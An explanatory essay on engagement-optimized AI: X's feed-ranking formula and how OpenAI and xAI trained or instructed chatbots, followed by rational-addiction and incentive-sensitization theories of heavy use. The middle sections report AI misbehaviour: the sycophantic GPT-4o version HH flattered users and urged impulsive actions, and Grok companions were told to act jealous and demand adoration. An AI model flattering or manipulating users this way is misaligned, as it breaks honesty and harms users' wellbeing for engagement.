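# Rational addiction and incentive sensitization as models of people who use engagement-optimized AI

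## Engagement-optimized AI and the dispute over its users' habits

Engagement-optimized AI means ranking systems and conversational models whose developers select outputs, directly or through a proxy, because they increase engagement. Engagement here is measured use, such as session length, the number of messages a person sends or the number of days on which they return. Social media feeds are the most familiar example, and some chatbots and AI companions are now examples too. Many people use these systems heavily every day and say they would rather use them less. Economists and neuroscientists have rival explanations for this, which differ on whether heavy use is a sign that people benefit.

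The best figures on the puzzle concern phones and social media. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a survey of 1,933 American adults they recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020. More than half felt that they used their smartphone too much. About 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while around 42 percent wanted no change. Most respondents also thought that the phone made their life better (19 percent thought it made life worse), so some, and probably many, thought that they used it too much and that it improved their life. People who answer Facebook advertisements don't represent the whole country, but the pattern is hard to attribute to a few unhappy users.

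There is more evidence that people return to chatbots than that they regret using them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Some of the most attached users want to keep their access rather than cut down. When OpenAI announced that it would retire its older ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still talked to that model every day, Fortune (2026) reported, and some of them protested.

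### Ranking a feed

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually clear case because X published its code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported. According to the documentation from X (2026), when a user opens the feed, the system loads a record of what that person recently liked, replied to and shared. It then collects candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the site. A model finds the others by turning the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked.

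For each post that remains, a transformer (the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots) estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, clicking, watching a video and "dwelling", or lingering on the post, are among them. The system combines the estimates into one score:

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the estimated probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives it. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and then shows the highest-scoring posts.

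Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts for 1, a repost for 10 and a block for −50. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a repost and no chance of a block, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An angry political post has a 5 percent chance of a like, a 6 percent chance of a repost and a 0.2 percent chance of a block, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.55 and appears first.

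The formula accounts for dislike if the user acts on it by blocking, muting or pressing "not interested". It has no term for the regret of a person who scrolls for an hour, presses nothing and later wishes they had gone to bed. The system records that hour as views and dwell time, which the transformer uses to choose the next evening's posts. Twitter had earlier released a formula of the same form, a weighted sum of predicted actions, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as the first that any major social media platform had made public.

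### Training and choosing a chatbot

A chatbot writes its replies instead of selecting them from existing posts, so it has to be optimized for engagement in a different way. OpenAI described its training process in detail after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the response.

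A finished candidate then goes through automated tests and hands-on trials by staff. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. Approval can therefore shape a model during training, and engagement can determine which of several trained models the public gets.

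For a ChatGPT update released in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose which version to release. Engineers made many versions and narrowed them to a handful. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on April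 25 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The episode shows that a large developer followed ratings and return rates when they conflicted with the judgment of its own expert testers. It does not prove that engagement metrics are misleading, though people often cite it as proof. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the people in the A/B test, and nobody has published figures on whether the average user of HH came to regret using it.

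OpenAI had relied on user ratings before HH. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that leaned heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some colleagues had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

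Developers can also write the aim of keeping users engaged into a chatbot's instructions. For *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (2026) obtained and verified the instructions for the AI companions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. One instruction was to demand the user's undivided adoration and be extremely jealous. Another was to throw in a fun question or a random story "if the convo stalls". Two people familiar with the company said that in meeting after meeting Musk had championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with the bot. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

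### What developers say they optimize for

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". How often people return is also a measure of engagement, so OpenAI still tracks engagement even though it gives less weight to time spent.

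The measure it kept matters inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year. In December the chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in a memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

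Advertising has since given OpenAI a motive to increase engagement. In 2026 the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, then moved to charging advertisers per click, which ties revenue to engagement, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* pointed out. This motive does not establish that ChatGPT is trained to maximize engagement, or guarantee that engagement will rise. Digiday cited estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May 2026, while the advertising pilot was running. Over a longer period, however, frequency of use has risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents company usage data showing that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

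The label "engagement-optimized" fits some of these systems better than others. It clearly fits X's feed, because X's published formula ranks posts by predicted engagement. It also fits Grok's companions, judging by their instructions. ChatGPT is a mixed case. OpenAI has trained it for approval, among other things, and in at least one instance chose a version partly because users came back to it more. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used session length or return visits as a reward during training. Kirk and colleagues write only that developers typically train AI models to win human approval in brief, isolated interactions, and then deploy them for sustained use.

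Approval may still work as a proxy for engagement, if the replies people rate highly also bring them back. HH did well on both approval and engagement. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning displays of personality and emotion and attempts to build a bond with the user. They found an average rise of about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Such a rise would be expected if approval pulls models toward companionship, but the trend alone isn't enough to establish the cause, since some developers may have wanted friendlier models for other reasons.

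### Habit, addiction and preference

In economics, a habit exists when using something now raises later use, and cutting down now lowers it. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem, which means using more than one planned to or would choose in advance. The two reinforce each other, because each lapse in self-control strengthens the habit. A habit alone need not be harmful, since practicing a skill or becoming familiar with a good tool also makes later use more likely. Some economists, including those who devised the theory of rational addiction, call a strong habit an addiction even without a self-control problem, so people who use the word often misunderstand one another.

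Psychiatrists use the word more strictly. The American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction, marked by difficulty controlling the behavior and persistence despite harm. It does not recognize social media addiction, as Allcott and colleagues note, or chatbot addiction, though its last full text revision came out some months before ChatGPT. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, includes gambling and gaming disorders but not social media or chatbot addiction. "Addicted" in a survey or headline about feeds or chatbots is therefore a description, not a diagnosis. Even without a recognized diagnosis, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms.

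The dispute involves two notions of preference. Revealed preference is the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. On this assumption, someone who opens an app forty times a day prefers opening it to the alternatives. Considered preferences are what a person would want their own use to be after informed, calm reflection. People's choices may match their considered preferences. A survey answer such as "I use my phone too much" is only weak evidence that they don't, because people answer surveys quickly and can wish for better habits without giving anything up. Philosophers and economists also disagree about how to work out what someone would want on reflection.

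### Two theories of the same behavior

According to the theory of rational addiction, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, habits are choices in which people take into account how using something now will change how much they later enjoy and want it. In this view, someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot does so because that pattern of use, including its future drawbacks, seems better to them than any alternative.

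The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the theory of incentive sensitization in 1993 to explain drug addiction. According to the theory, repeated exposure to a reward can lastingly strengthen the brain's "wanting", the pull that the reward and its cues exert, without a matching increase in "liking", the pleasure it gives. A person may then seek the reward more and more while enjoying it no more than before, even against their own considered judgment.

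The two models have different implications for version HH. If its users were rational addicts in Becker and Murphy's sense, their more frequent return was good evidence that HH served them better than the other candidates, at least insofar as they could foresee the habit's effects on them. OpenAI's remark about a product "useful enough to come back to" relies on the same inference from choice to benefit. If HH had instead strengthened only "wanting", the A/B test would have shown the same rise in daily return, but OpenAI could not have inferred from it whether anyone was better off. In that case, a company that tunes its product by return rates may be training users to come back for something they do not much enjoy.

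Under incentive sensitization, heavy use of a product shows neither that it benefits people nor that it harms them. Deciding that requires other evidence, such as what people enjoy, what they plan, and how they fare when they use less. Even proof that people overuse a product does not show that it is bad for them overall. Allcott and colleagues think that many people use social media more than they would choose in advance, but stress that those same people can still get substantial value from it.

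## The rational addiction model: habits as forward-looking choices

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addictions, even strong ones, usually fit the standard economic account of behavior, in which people have stable preferences and consider the future when they choose. They included strong habits involving work, television, religion and other people, as well as heroin and cigarettes. By "rational" they meant only that a person follows a consistent plan to maximize utility over time, where utility measures how well things go for a person by that person's own preferences. Someone who cares little about next year, or whose habit is ruining their health, can be rational in this sense.

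### Use, habit stock and the full price

In the model, a person's utility at any moment depends on current use of the habit-forming good (c), the habit stock (S) and everything else the person consumes (y):

u = u(y, c, S)

The habit stock is accumulated past use. Current use adds to it, and a fraction δ of it fades in each period:

change in S = c − δS

The person chooses a whole path of use to maximize lifetime utility within a lifetime budget, discounting later utility at a rate σ. A high σ means the person cares much less about the future than about the present.

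Because today's use adds to tomorrow's stock, Becker and Murphy define the full price of a good as its market price plus the money value of the future harm that the extra use will do, or minus the future benefit if the habit is a good one. Suppose a cigarette costs 50 cents and its later effects on health and earnings are as bad, seen from today, as losing $2. Its full price is $2.50, and a rational smoker lights it only if the immediate benefit is worth at least that much.

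The future part of the full price depends on both rates. If one more unit of stock does a constant harm h in every period, the harm adds up to h/(σ + δ). This total is smaller when the habit fades quickly, since the extra stock is soon gone, and when the person discounts the future heavily. Becker and Murphy therefore expect present-oriented people to be more prone to harmful addictions. They expect people with beneficial habits, such as joggers and religious people, to be future-oriented, because the rewards come late.

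### Reinforcement, tolerance and adjacent complementarity

Past use affects the user in two ways. Reinforcement means that a larger habit stock raises the value of one more unit of use (u_cS > 0). Tolerance means that a larger stock leaves the user less satisfied overall at the same level of use (u_S < 0). A drinker can therefore want the next drink more than a novice does and still enjoy the evening less. In the model, only harmful habits involve tolerance in this sense.

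Reinforcement alone does not make a habit grow. As the stock builds up, one more unit of use becomes more attractive, but its full price may rise too, because further harm is often worse for someone who has already suffered a lot of it. Use goes up with past use only if the first effect outweighs the second. Becker and Murphy show that this happens when

(σ + 2δ)u_cS > −u_SS

Here u_SS measures how quickly the harm of extra stock worsens as the stock grows, and u also includes the habit's effect on earnings. When the inequality holds, the good has adjacent complementarity, meaning that using more now raises use in nearby later periods. Becker and Murphy define a potentially addictive good as one with this property.

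With invented values of σ = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and u_cS = 0.2, the left side is 1.05 × 0.2 = 0.21. Past use then raises present use if −u_SS is 0.1, but lowers it if −u_SS is 0.3. Reinforcement is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the user holds back because the harm worsens more steeply.

The condition can hold whether the stock is good or bad for the person overall, so jogging and heroin can both meet it. Since the quantities in the condition vary between people, a good can be addictive for one person and not for another.

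### A chatbot user who looks ahead, and one who does not

Suppose that someone talks to a chatbot for c minutes a day and gets this much utility from the day (all of the numbers are invented):

u = 60c − c²/2 + 0.2cS − 30S

The first two terms are the immediate value of the conversation. The first minute is worth 60, and each further minute is worth one less than the minute before. The term 0.2cS is reinforcement, which might come from shared jokes or from the user's growing skill with the tool. The last term is the lasting cost of the habit, such as lost sleep or neglected friends. Each night the stock moves halfway toward that day's use:

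next day's S = 0.5(S + c)

S is thus a running average of past minutes in which recent days count most. If the user talks for the same number of minutes every day, S settles at that number. Putting S = c into the formula for utility gives the value of any constant routine:

u = 60c − 0.5c² + 0.2c² − 30c = 30c − 0.3c²

A farsighted user who cares about every future day as much as today counts the later effects of each minute. One extra minute now adds half a minute to tomorrow's stock, a quarter to the next day's, and so on, for a total of one. Each unit of stock changes utility by 0.2c − 30. The best plan therefore settles where the value of one more minute now and its later effects sum to zero:

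(60 − c + 0.2S) + (0.2c − 30) = 0

With S = c this becomes 30 − 0.6c = 0, so the user settles at 50 minutes a day, with a utility of 30 × 50 − 0.3 × 2,500 = 750. The last minute adds 20 to utility today and reduces later utility by 20. The chatbot is free in this example, so its full price is entirely that future loss.

A user who ignores the habit keeps talking until one more minute adds nothing to that day's utility, which means 60 − c + 0.2S = 0. With S = c, that gives 0.8c = 60, or 75 minutes. The last of those minutes lowers later utility by 15 units. This routine's utility is 30 × 75 − 0.3 × 5,625 = 562.5, a quarter less than the attainable 750.

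Starting from a habit stock of zero, the farsighted user talks for about 39 minutes on the first day and gets a utility of about 1,580. The user who ignores the habit talks for 60 minutes and gets 1,800. A one-day trial would therefore favor ignoring the habit, even though the farsighted user has the better day from the third day on and is ahead in total by the fifth.

The heavier user would still be worse off giving up the chatbot, since no use at all yields zero. Becker and Murphy's definition would even count this user as rational if they ignored the habit because they were completely indifferent to the future, rather than because they failed to notice the habit. Becker and Murphy wondered, though, whether such a person should be called rational.

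### Thresholds, binges and quitting "cold turkey"

The farsighted user in the example ends up at 50 minutes from any starting point. Economists call this a stable steady state, meaning a level to which use returns after a disturbance. Becker and Murphy were more interested in unstable ones, from which a small disturbance sends use further and further away. It follows from their equations that a steady state is unstable when

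(σ + 2δ)u_cS > −u_SS − δ(σ + δ)u_cc

This condition resembles the one for adjacent complementarity, but an added positive term makes it harder to meet, so only strong habits meet it. The term is positive because u_cc, the change in the value of each further unit used at one time, is negative.

An unstable steady state acts as a threshold. Suppose a chatbot user has a threshold at a habit stock of 40 minutes and a stable steady state at 90. The best plan is to taper off to nothing from a stock of 35, but to build up to 90 from a stock of 45. A lonely month that raises the stock from 35 to 45 can start a habit that outlasts the loneliness, even if the person's underlying preferences stay the same and they make no mistake in planning. Becker and Murphy's example was heroin use by American soldiers in Vietnam, though they acknowledged that most veterans gave up drugs after coming home. Thresholds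 would also explain why many people smoke heavily or not at all, and few smoke a little.

Critics of an earlier version of the theory complained that it portrayed addicts as happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that stress, bereavement or divorce can lower a person's utility while making the addictive good more valuable to them. On this account, people become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if someone took the good away. That last claim follows from the assumption that addicts are choosing well, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

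When reinforcement is stronger still, moderate use becomes a poor compromise, because the stock of past use is large enough to do harm but too small to make further use very rewarding. The best choice is then heavy use or none, and a small change in circumstances can switch it from one to the other. The model thus explains quitting "cold turkey", or all at once. A smoker who stops abruptly accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later, and the model can explain why tapering off failed without assuming weakness of will. Becker and Murphy also considered failed attempts to quit consistent with rationality, since a rational smoker may have to try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before finding a bearable way to stop. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot, and argued that both will act once the long-term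 benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term losses.

The comparison between smokers and single people is strained, because a single person needs someone else's consent to marry, while a smoker seems to be failing to carry out a decision that is theirs alone. Becker and Murphy can describe the smoker's behavior without assuming such a failure, but this does not rule out that the smoker is failing in this way.

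In the model, binges require two stocks. In Becker and Murphy's example, eating builds up both "eating capital", which makes a person want to eat more and fades fast, and weight, which discourages eating and changes slowly. A person who starts to overeat builds up eating capital quickly. Weight rises more slowly but eventually reduces eating, and eating capital then falls so far that eating stays low even after weight begins to drop. Once weight is low enough, eating increases and the cycle starts again. If the two stocks worked this way, a planner who foresaw the cycle would still binge.

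### Lasting and temporary price changes

The model's most useful predictions concern prices, because researchers can observe them. Suppose a new fee or irritating advertisements reduce the utility of using the chatbot by 6 units a minute. If the change is permanent, the farsighted user's condition becomes 30 − 6 − 0.6c = 0, and use eventually falls from 50 minutes to 40. For the user who ignores the habit, the condition becomes 54 + 0.2c = c, and use falls from 75 minutes to 67.5. The table gives these figures and the daily minutes each user would choose in some shorter-lived situations.

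| Situation | Farsighted user | User who ignores the habit |
|---|---|---|
| No price | 50 | 75 |
| Surprise price that lasts one day | 43.9 | 69 |
| First day of a surprise price that is permanent | 42.2 | 69 |
| Permanent price, in the long run | 40 | 67.5 |
| Day before a permanent price, announced in advance | 48.3 | 75 |

A lasting price rise affects a farsighted user more than a temporary one, starting on the first day. If conversations will be expensive next month, a taste for them is worth less, so the user has less reason to develop one now. The effect then grows as the old habit fades. Becker and Murphy concluded that a drug crackdown that raises street prices for a few weeks may reduce demand only a little, even where a lasting rise would reduce it a lot. They thought this might also explain why people believe addicts hardly respond to price.

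Both users respond more in the long run than on the first day, so a delayed response is a sign of habit, not foresight. But the farsighted user starts cutting back after the announcement, before the price changes, while the other user doesn't respond until it changes.

### Cigarettes, and then milk

Smokers seem to give the future some weight. Becker and Murphy cited an estimate that, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, news about the health risks had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, even though the worst harm to them was decades away. These figures do not show, however, that smokers gave the future the exact weight that a consistent lifetime plan requires.

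Becker and Murphy joined with the economist Michael Grossman on a more demanding test, *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). In its simplest form, the equation behind it is

use this year = a + b₁ × use last year + b₂ × price this year + b₃ × use next year

A positive b₁ indicates a habit. A positive b₃ is supposed to indicate foresight, because in the model present and future smoking make each other more worthwhile, so a smoker who plans to smoke less next year has a reason to smoke less now. This year's and next year's smoking could be correlated for many other reasons, so economists use past and future prices to isolate the part of smoking that price changes explain.

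The cigarette data fit the model. Future consumption predicted current consumption, and the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. Murphy was fairly modest about the result in *Interview with Kevin Murphy* (Clement, 2009). On a scale where smokers who ignore future prices score zero and fully rational smokers score one, he put the data at about 0.7 or 0.75, which he called "a 75 percent victory". *A Theory of Natural Addiction* (Smith and Tasnádi, 2007) reports that later studies of cigarettes also mostly supported the prediction about announced price rises.

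In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst then applied the standard test to Canadian data on groceries. Milk, eggs and oranges appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. To find out why, they ran the test on simulated consumers who had no addiction. It often indicated rational addiction anyway, particularly when consumption changed slowly from one period to the next. When consumption changes slowly, last year's and next year's figures both predict this year's well, even if no one plans ahead. The test also gave wrong results if even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

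The milk result removes most of the support that the theory had drawn from passing this test on aggregate data (totals or averages for a whole population), which usually change slowly. It does not refute the theory, since cigarettes could be rationally addictive even if milk also passes the test.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, blamed the equation. A person following the best plan must satisfy it, they pointed out, but so would infinitely many other paths, nearly all of which have use growing without limit. They worked out the one path that a rational user would actually take and estimated that instead. Their version drops next year's use and asks whether next year's *price* affects use today:

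use today = a + ρ × last period's use + γ₁ × last price + γ₂ × current price + γ₃ × next price

If γ₃ differs from zero, people are looking ahead. Dragone and Raggi tested their method on 2,000 simulated consumers, with 1,000 histories each, who had persistent habits but no foresight. The method did not wrongly classify them as forward-looking. When Dragone and Raggi reanalyzed the Canadian data with this method, cigarettes still looked addictive, but milk, eggs and oranges no longer did.

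This is a good technical reply, and it leaves the evidence on cigarettes stronger than the milk result suggested, but it has limits. Dragone and Raggi count a response in either direction as foresight, including a rise in buying before prices go up, which they note could be stockpiling. A smoker who stocks up before a tax increase is anticipating the price but may not be planning the habit. Price data of this kind also cannot separate consistent planners from people who foresee their habit but give extra weight to the present. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) modeled such people, and Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that the model's predictions have the same form as those for consistent planners, so no sharp test distinguishes the two. Evidence that smokers anticipate prices is therefore compatible with a self-control problem.

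### Whether anyone plans this way

The economist Ole Rogeberg thinks better statistics would not save the theory. In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), he called it unfalsifiable and said it rested on wildly inaccurate assumptions that economists defend with ad hoc stories. In a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2009) posted on his blog, Rogeberg wrote that, under the theory, people inject heroin at increasing rates because they have mapped out their future consumption and found this to be the best way of adjusting their "addiction stocks".

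Taken literally, the model describes a heroin user who has compared entire lifetime paths and is carrying out the best one. Sales of a drug can rise and fall as they would under such a plan without anyone having made one, because simpler processes can produce similar sales. People might cut down when they hear of a coming tax rise because the news reminds them that they meant to quit, or they might copy friends who are cutting down. Economists often answer that a model need only predict behavior "as if" people were optimizing. That is good enough for forecasting tax revenue, but not for inferring that users are better off, which depends on their having actually weighed the costs.

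Rogeberg has accepted part of the "as if" defense. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) argued in *A defence of absurd theories in economics* that a theory with plainly false assumptions can still be a convenient summary of facts, provided that economists use it only to work out what those facts imply. In a retrospective in *Addiction Classics*, Røgeberg (2020) judged that the 1988 paper succeeded as a contribution to rational choice theory and might have statistical uses. He dismissed it as an explanation of real addiction and as a way to assess whether addictions leave people better or worse off.

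His claim that the theory cannot be falsified is too strong for the original model, which predicts that people will smoke less after a future price rise is announced. The data could have shown no change. The claim is fairer when applied to the whole family of later models, which, as Røgeberg observes, economists kept extending to match more patterns of consumption. If economists can explain bingeing, abstaining, relapse and regret by adding another stock or another belief to the theory, its fit with any one of these patterns is weak evidence for it.

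Murphy defends the model more with the reasons people give for their choices than with mathematics. He told Clement that hardly anyone quits smoking because they don't enjoy it. They quit because they worry about their health or their children, or because it costs too much, and nonsmokers give similar reasons for never starting. This is decent evidence that thinking about the future affects what people do, but weaker evidence that they follow a consistent plan, since many who worry about their health go on smoking for years.

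Smith and Tasnádi defend a different part of the theory, the link between past and present use. Heroin imitates chemicals that the body makes and that help guide feeding in many animals. They argue that an animal that learns to return to a rich source of food is forming a useful habit, and that adjacent complementarity can emerge from this kind of learning without planning. On their account, harmful addiction arises when an animal that learns this way encounters a substance that did not exist in the environment in which the learning process evolved. If they are right, Becker and Murphy's equations could describe habits accurately even though nobody solves them, but the habits would be optimal only for conditions that users no longer live in.

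### Regret among rational users

In the basic model, people know from the start how a habit will affect them, so they regret it only if something unexpected happens. But real addicts often regret their habits. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) accounts for this by changing what people know while keeping them fully rational. In this version, an addictive good harms some people more than others, and people are unsure beforehand how susceptible they are. They can learn more only by using the good.

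Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking up an AI companion is worth 10 over a lifetime to a person who is not vulnerable to a harmful habit and −50 to a person who is. Someone who thinks they have a 10 percent chance of being vulnerable expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so they start. If that estimate is right, things go well for nine in ten such people. The tenth learns that they are vulnerable only by developing the habit, and by then their stock of past use may have crossed the threshold beyond which continuing is their best remaining option. That person wishes they had never started, though the choice was reasonable given what they knew.

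People's beliefs about their own risk therefore matter a lot. If the true chance for someone like this is 20 percent, the expected value is 8 − 10 = −2, and they should have stayed away. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that the people most likely to fall into a harmful addiction are those who are prone to it and believe that "it could not happen to them". They respond correctly to each new piece of evidence, but they start from an optimistic guess and get the evidence through use.

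This is the most plausible version of the rational model for a new product, because early users have few earlier users to learn from. It also weakens the inference that people benefit from what they choose, since a person can choose sensibly and still end up worse off than if they had never started. In a follow-up, *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour*, Orphanides and Zervos (1998) assumed that past use makes people discount the future more heavily, so that a person becomes more short-sighted as the habit grows.

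In the 1995 model, users regret their past choices. A user may wish they had never opened the app but still think, given the habit they now have, that tonight's session is worth its full price. That user would not pay for software that locked them out of it. If someone would pay for the lock, a lack of information at the start does not explain their problem.

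## The incentive-sensitization model: "wanting" that grows apart from "liking"

The rational model does not easily explain someone who opens an app every night but would pay for software to block it. Incentive sensitization offers an explanation. Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, asked why addicts crave drugs, why the craving can return years after they quit, and whether they crave drugs because they enjoy them.

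At the time, most researchers thought that people took drugs either for pleasure or to avoid withdrawal. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) points out gaps in both explanations. People become addicted to nicotine, which is not strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. People also often relapse months or years after detoxification, when they have no withdrawal left to escape.

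Robinson and Berridge proposed that the brain chemical dopamine makes people "want" rewards but does not make them pleasant. In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and its cues, a lasting change they call sensitization. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for other reasons, such as fitting in or relieving distress. They intend the theory to explain the intense urges of people who keep using a drug, or go back to it, despite sincerely wanting to stop.

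### Three parts of reward

*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. Suppose someone walks past a bakery. Having learned that the smell means fresh bread is the learning component, the pull toward the door is "wanting", and the pleasure of the first bite is "liking". The three usually go together, so people have little reason to notice that they are separate.

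Wanting, without quotation marks, is an ordinary desire for a goal the person could state, such as saving money. "Wanting" comes in bursts, when a person meets a cue for a reward or vividly imagines it. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) gives the example of a recovering addict who genuinely wants to abstain but still "wants" the drug, and relapses when reminded of it.

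"Wanting" can even be unconscious. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel and the other gave salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

### Rats that enjoy sugar but will not eat

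In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. They knew that animals with less dopamine ate less and worked less for food, and took this to mean that the animals enjoyed food less. But an animal might stop seeking food it would still enjoy. To tell the difference, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on the animal seeking anything.

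Researchers found a way to measure "liking" from facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. In a typical test, such as the one in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026), researchers run a weak sugar solution into a rat's mouth through a tube for a minute, film the rat from below, and score "liking" from its tongue movements and paw licks.

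In *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) used this test on rats whose dopamine cells they had destroyed with a toxin. Berridge and Robinson (1998) later extended the experiments in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they showed normal "liking" when sugar reached their mouths.

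The rats' reactions could change, which suggests that the expressions reflected pleasure and were not just fixed reflexes. After learning to avoid a sweet taste, the rats gaped at it, and a drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" of another sweet taste. The rats could therefore still learn new likes and dislikes with almost no dopamine.

Raising dopamine increases "wanting", again without changing "liking". When Berridge and a colleague stimulated rats' dopamine systems through implanted electrodes, the rats ate four times as much but showed no more "liking". Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that leaves about 70 percent more dopamine than normal between their brain cells. On a runway leading to a sweet reward, these mice left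 the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and learned in fewer trials. They showed no more "liking" than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever rats came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge call this "wanting what hurts". The experiment shows that "wanting" can occur without any pleasure, though only under direct brain stimulation. Robinson and Berridge think few human addicts reach that point.

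### Where the brain produces pleasure

Dopamine-driven "wanting" depends on a large network that runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, and other areas. "Liking" depends on a few much smaller sites, which Berridge and his colleagues call hedonic hotspots. According to Berridge and Robinson, the hotspot in the accumbens is about one cubic millimeter in a rat and probably about a cubic centimeter in a person, and it fills a tenth of the accumbens. Stimulating the other nine-tenths can cause intense "wanting" but cannot increase "liking".

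Injecting opioids or cannabis-like chemicals into a hotspot makes rats "like" sugar more, but stimulating dopamine there does not. Damage to another hotspot, in the nearby ventral pallidum, makes rats react to sugar with disgust. Berridge and Robinson suggest that the small size and fragility of this system may be why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

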